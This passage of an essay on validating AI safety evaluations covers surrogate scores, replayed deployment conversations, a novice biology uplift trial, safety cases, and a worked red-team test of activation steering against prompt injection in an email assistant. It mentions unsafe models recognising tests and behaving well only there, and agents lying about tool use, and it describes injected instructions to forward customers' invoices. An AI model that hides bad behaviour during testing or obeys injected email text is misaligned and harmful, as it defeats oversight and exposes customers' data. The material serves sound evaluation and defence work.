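The company can use the score in place of the outcome test only if it has a record of many comparable past changes in which the effect on the score predicted the effect on the outcome. Prentice's criterion for a surrogate can't replace this record, because it concerns what happens within a single trial. Schultzberg proves that a measure can meet the criterion in every trial and still not predict effects on the outcome from one trial to the next, and that the reverse is also possible.

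A correlation between safety measures across models isn't enough either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks covering 41 models, reports a correlation of 0.72 between safety scores on one benchmark, AgentHarm, and resistance to jailbreaks, after controlling for general knowledge. This could help a customer choose between models, but a developer who raises one model's AgentHarm score can't conclude that the model has become harder to jailbreak.

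Noise makes a good measure look worse than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects of different changes on the score have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so only 0.8 of the observed variation is real. For the outcome, the share is 0.5. Suppose the true R² is 0.6, meaning that effects on the score account for 60% of the variation in effects on the outcome. The company will then observe an R² of about

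0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and may discard a useful measure unless it corrects for the noise.

Mixing different kinds of change can make a score look predictive when it isn't. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes and, within each, the score does not predict the outcome. But one group does better on both the score and the outcome, so pooling them gives an R² of 0.81. A record that combined small prompt edits with new models could easily mislead in the same way. A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In one example, a judge recognises good answers 3 percentage points less often in the new version, which turns a real gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25.

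Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. After correction for noise, R² was 0.023. To skip the A/B test, a new headline would have needed to raise the rating by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 still required one. The measurements were fairly precise, so noise doesn't explain the weak relationship. The mismatch between clarity and clicks may explain it, and a rating designed to predict clicks might have done better.

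Even a score with a good record needs checking once it has replaced the test. A company that launches high-scoring changes without A/B tests no longer learns whether high scores still lead to good outcomes, and its engineers may find ways to raise the score without improving the product. Schultzberg proposes running the A/B test anyway on a random share of the changes that qualify to skip it. In a simulation where very high scores stopped leading to good outcomes, auditing 40% of those changes revealed the problem in 96% of runs, while monitoring only the changes that still needed a test revealed it in 1.7%.

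All of this evidence is commercial, and nobody seems to have published a comparable record for safety interventions. Such a record might list 50 changes to unlearning methods, with the effect of each on WMDP scores and on what skilled attackers could extract. Chen and colleagues took a step towards this with a score for unlearning edits that predicted resistance to relearning, but they tested it on invented facts.

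*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, compares predictions about whole models with their behaviour after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these answers and in real use after the model's release. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate of forbidden content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

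The correlation makes the method look better than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the main test, on GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It also underestimated the rate of one failure, the pointless use of web search as a calculator, by a factor of 21. Still, a developer could replay conversations in the same way with and without an intervention, which would be a good test of side effects in ordinary use. It would test resistance to determined attackers poorly, because they are rare in ordinary conversations.

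### A trial with people in a laboratory

Replayed conversations show what a model writes, but not whether anyone could use it to do harm. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to only the internet. They registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

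Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling novices' success rate or cutting it by about three-quarters.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results suggested that AI helped. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

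The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, and its cloning task was simpler than real cloning. The AI models date from mid-2025 and had their safety classifiers turned off, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

AI had a much clearer effect on screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and computer tasks, using models from about the same period. AI raised the odds of a correct answer about fourfold (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. The difference between the two studies' results suggests that on-screen scores are a risky surrogate for laboratory success, though it doesn't measure exactly how much of the benefit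 is lost in the laboratory, because the studies used different people and tasks.

Both studies compared AI with no AI, so neither tested a safety intervention. Adding a third group that uses a safeguarded model would test one. But a safeguard can only remove help that the model gives. If AI hardly raises novices' success, even a perfect safeguard will make no visible difference in a trial of this size. Researchers would first have to find a task on which the model without safeguards clearly helps.

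### Cost, danger and unrealistic attackers

Developers can object that outcome tests are slow and expensive, and Hong and colleagues' trial certainly was. The size of the test can depend on the stakes, though. Kaur sets the required likelihood ratio at

t = 1/(L × O)

where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. With even odds and a mistake 100 times worse than a delay, t is 0.01, which takes 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1%. If the mistake is only ten times worse, 458 are enough.

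Outsiders can also do some of this with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated OpenAI's replay method with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions of failure rates in real use were typically wrong by a factor of three or four. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with agents' work, such as lying about the use of tools, so an independent group could use this method to check a chatbot but not an agent.

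Some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, are too dangerous to test directly. Testers can use a harmless virus, a simulated bank or a planted file, but these are surrogates too, and someone has to argue that each resembles the real thing. When a harm is very rare, adding trials doesn't solve the problem. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials can't halve its odds. Other evidence then has to support the claim. For example, if a separate program blocks every large payment, engineers can check its code instead of waiting for a rare failure.

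Test attackers may also be stronger than real ones. Nasr and colleagues gave theirs plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. They don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary chips can break it in 24 hours. A school that runs a homework assistant may reasonably care more about what a student can do in ten minutes. Testers can serve both purposes by reporting how many attackers succeed within ten minutes, an hour and a day. The objection that test attackers are too strong is weakest for attacks that people can copy or automate.

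### How a safety case combines evidence

No single test covers every way a system could do harm, so developers sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Developers of an assistant that might help with biological weapons could argue that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, that classifiers block most attempts to extract the rest, and that the company would notice and fix a break quickly. Relearning tests would support the first step, attacks by paid testers would support the second, and a practice response to a staged break would support the third. The developers should also state how much protection remains if one step fails.

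When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If one test halves the odds that a system is unsafe and an independent test divides them by nine, together they divide the odds by eighteen. This fails when the tests share a weakness. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of recognising every test and behaving well in all of them. Then no number of clean tests can bring the combined likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe below 0.1, and someone who started with even odds would still have to give the model at least a one-in-eleven chance of being unsafe.

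Further tests of the same kind can't close that gap, but other evidence can narrow it, such as Anthropic's experiment in steering Sonnet 4.5 away from test awareness, or monitoring after release. Kaur would like to calculate the most that each kind of evidence, including interpretability findings and trials with people, can contribute, but has done so only for tests of behaviour. Kaur also doubts that such calculations will fit real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative argument.

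### A worked test

Suppose a company runs an email assistant that can read customers' messages and send replies and files. Outsiders attack it with prompt injections, such as a hidden instruction to forward the customer's invoices. Engineers find a direction in the model's activations that is strong when the assistant treats text in an email as an instruction, and they subtract it while the assistant reads. On 500 known attacks, this lowers the success rate from 40% to 1%. Adding only a one-sentence warning to the system prompt lowers it to 4%.

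The company wants to claim that the steering helps against outsiders who know how it works, can only send emails, and have eight hours. It prepares four versions of the finished product: the bare assistant, one with the warning, one with the warning and a random steering direction, and one with the warning and the engineers' direction. The steered versions keep the warning because it adds almost no overhead.

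An outside organisation recruits 84 experienced testers. Each first spends an hour attacking the bare assistant, which serves as the positive control. If most can't break it, the test is too weak to be worth continuing. The organisation then randomly assigns 42 testers to the version with only the warning and 42 to the version with the engineers' direction. Each tester works alone for eight hours, earns a bonus for stealing a planted file, and counts as one trial, however many emails they send. If the true success rates are 70% and 40%, groups of this size give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The testing takes 756 hours, less than half the time testers spent on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers.

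An automated program also attacks all four versions, tuned separately to each. It starts afresh 100 times per version and is allowed up to 1,000 emails each time. If the random direction does as well as the engineers' direction, the engineers' account of the mechanism is wrong. Afterwards, the human testers share their methods for two days and try again, because anyone could use an attack once it was published.

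To compare benefits with side effects, the company estimates what happens in a month with a million tasks, 200 copied attacks and 5 tailored ones. It puts the cost of each theft at $5,000.

| Per month | Warning only | Warning and steering |
|---|---|---|
| Copied attacks that succeed | 8 | 2 |
| Tailored attacks that succeed | 3.5 | 2 |
| Cost of thefts | $57,500 | $20,000 |

The steering would save $37,500 a month. If an ordinary failed task costs a customer $2 in lost time, the steering stops being worthwhile once it causes 18,750 extra failures a month, or about 1.9% of tasks. If a message sent to the wrong person costs $500, 75 of them would cancel the savings.

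By the rule of three, 40,000 tasks without a new misdirected message give 95% confidence that the rate is below 75 in a million. The company therefore replays 40,000 past tasks in a copy of the system that can't send real mail. Each task comes from a different customer, so the trials are roughly independent. A program compares the two versions' recipients. If it finds one new misdirected message, the upper bound rises to about 119 in a million, and the company has to test more tasks or drop the steering. People also grade 2,000 of the tasks without knowing which version did them. If one version succeeds and the other fails on about 1.5% of tasks, the grading measures the extra failure rate to within about half a percentage point.

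Steering vectors can weaken refusal, so the outside team also tries jailbreaks on 400 harmful requests with the steering on and off. Because some customers fine-tune the assistant on their own emails, the team fine-tunes it at five learning rates, three times each, and repeats the automated attack after 50, 500 and 5,000 steps. The team writes down its decision rules before the test begins and publishes the counts whatever the result.

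Suppose that 30 of the 42 testers beat the warning alone and 19 beat the steering. The difference is 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 47. At the low end, the steering would prevent only 0.3 tailored thefts a month, but it would also prevent the six copied ones and so still save about $31,500. If the side effects are small enough, the company should adopt it. The company could then claim that the steering makes theft harder, but should add that 19 of 42 testers still stole the file within a working day.
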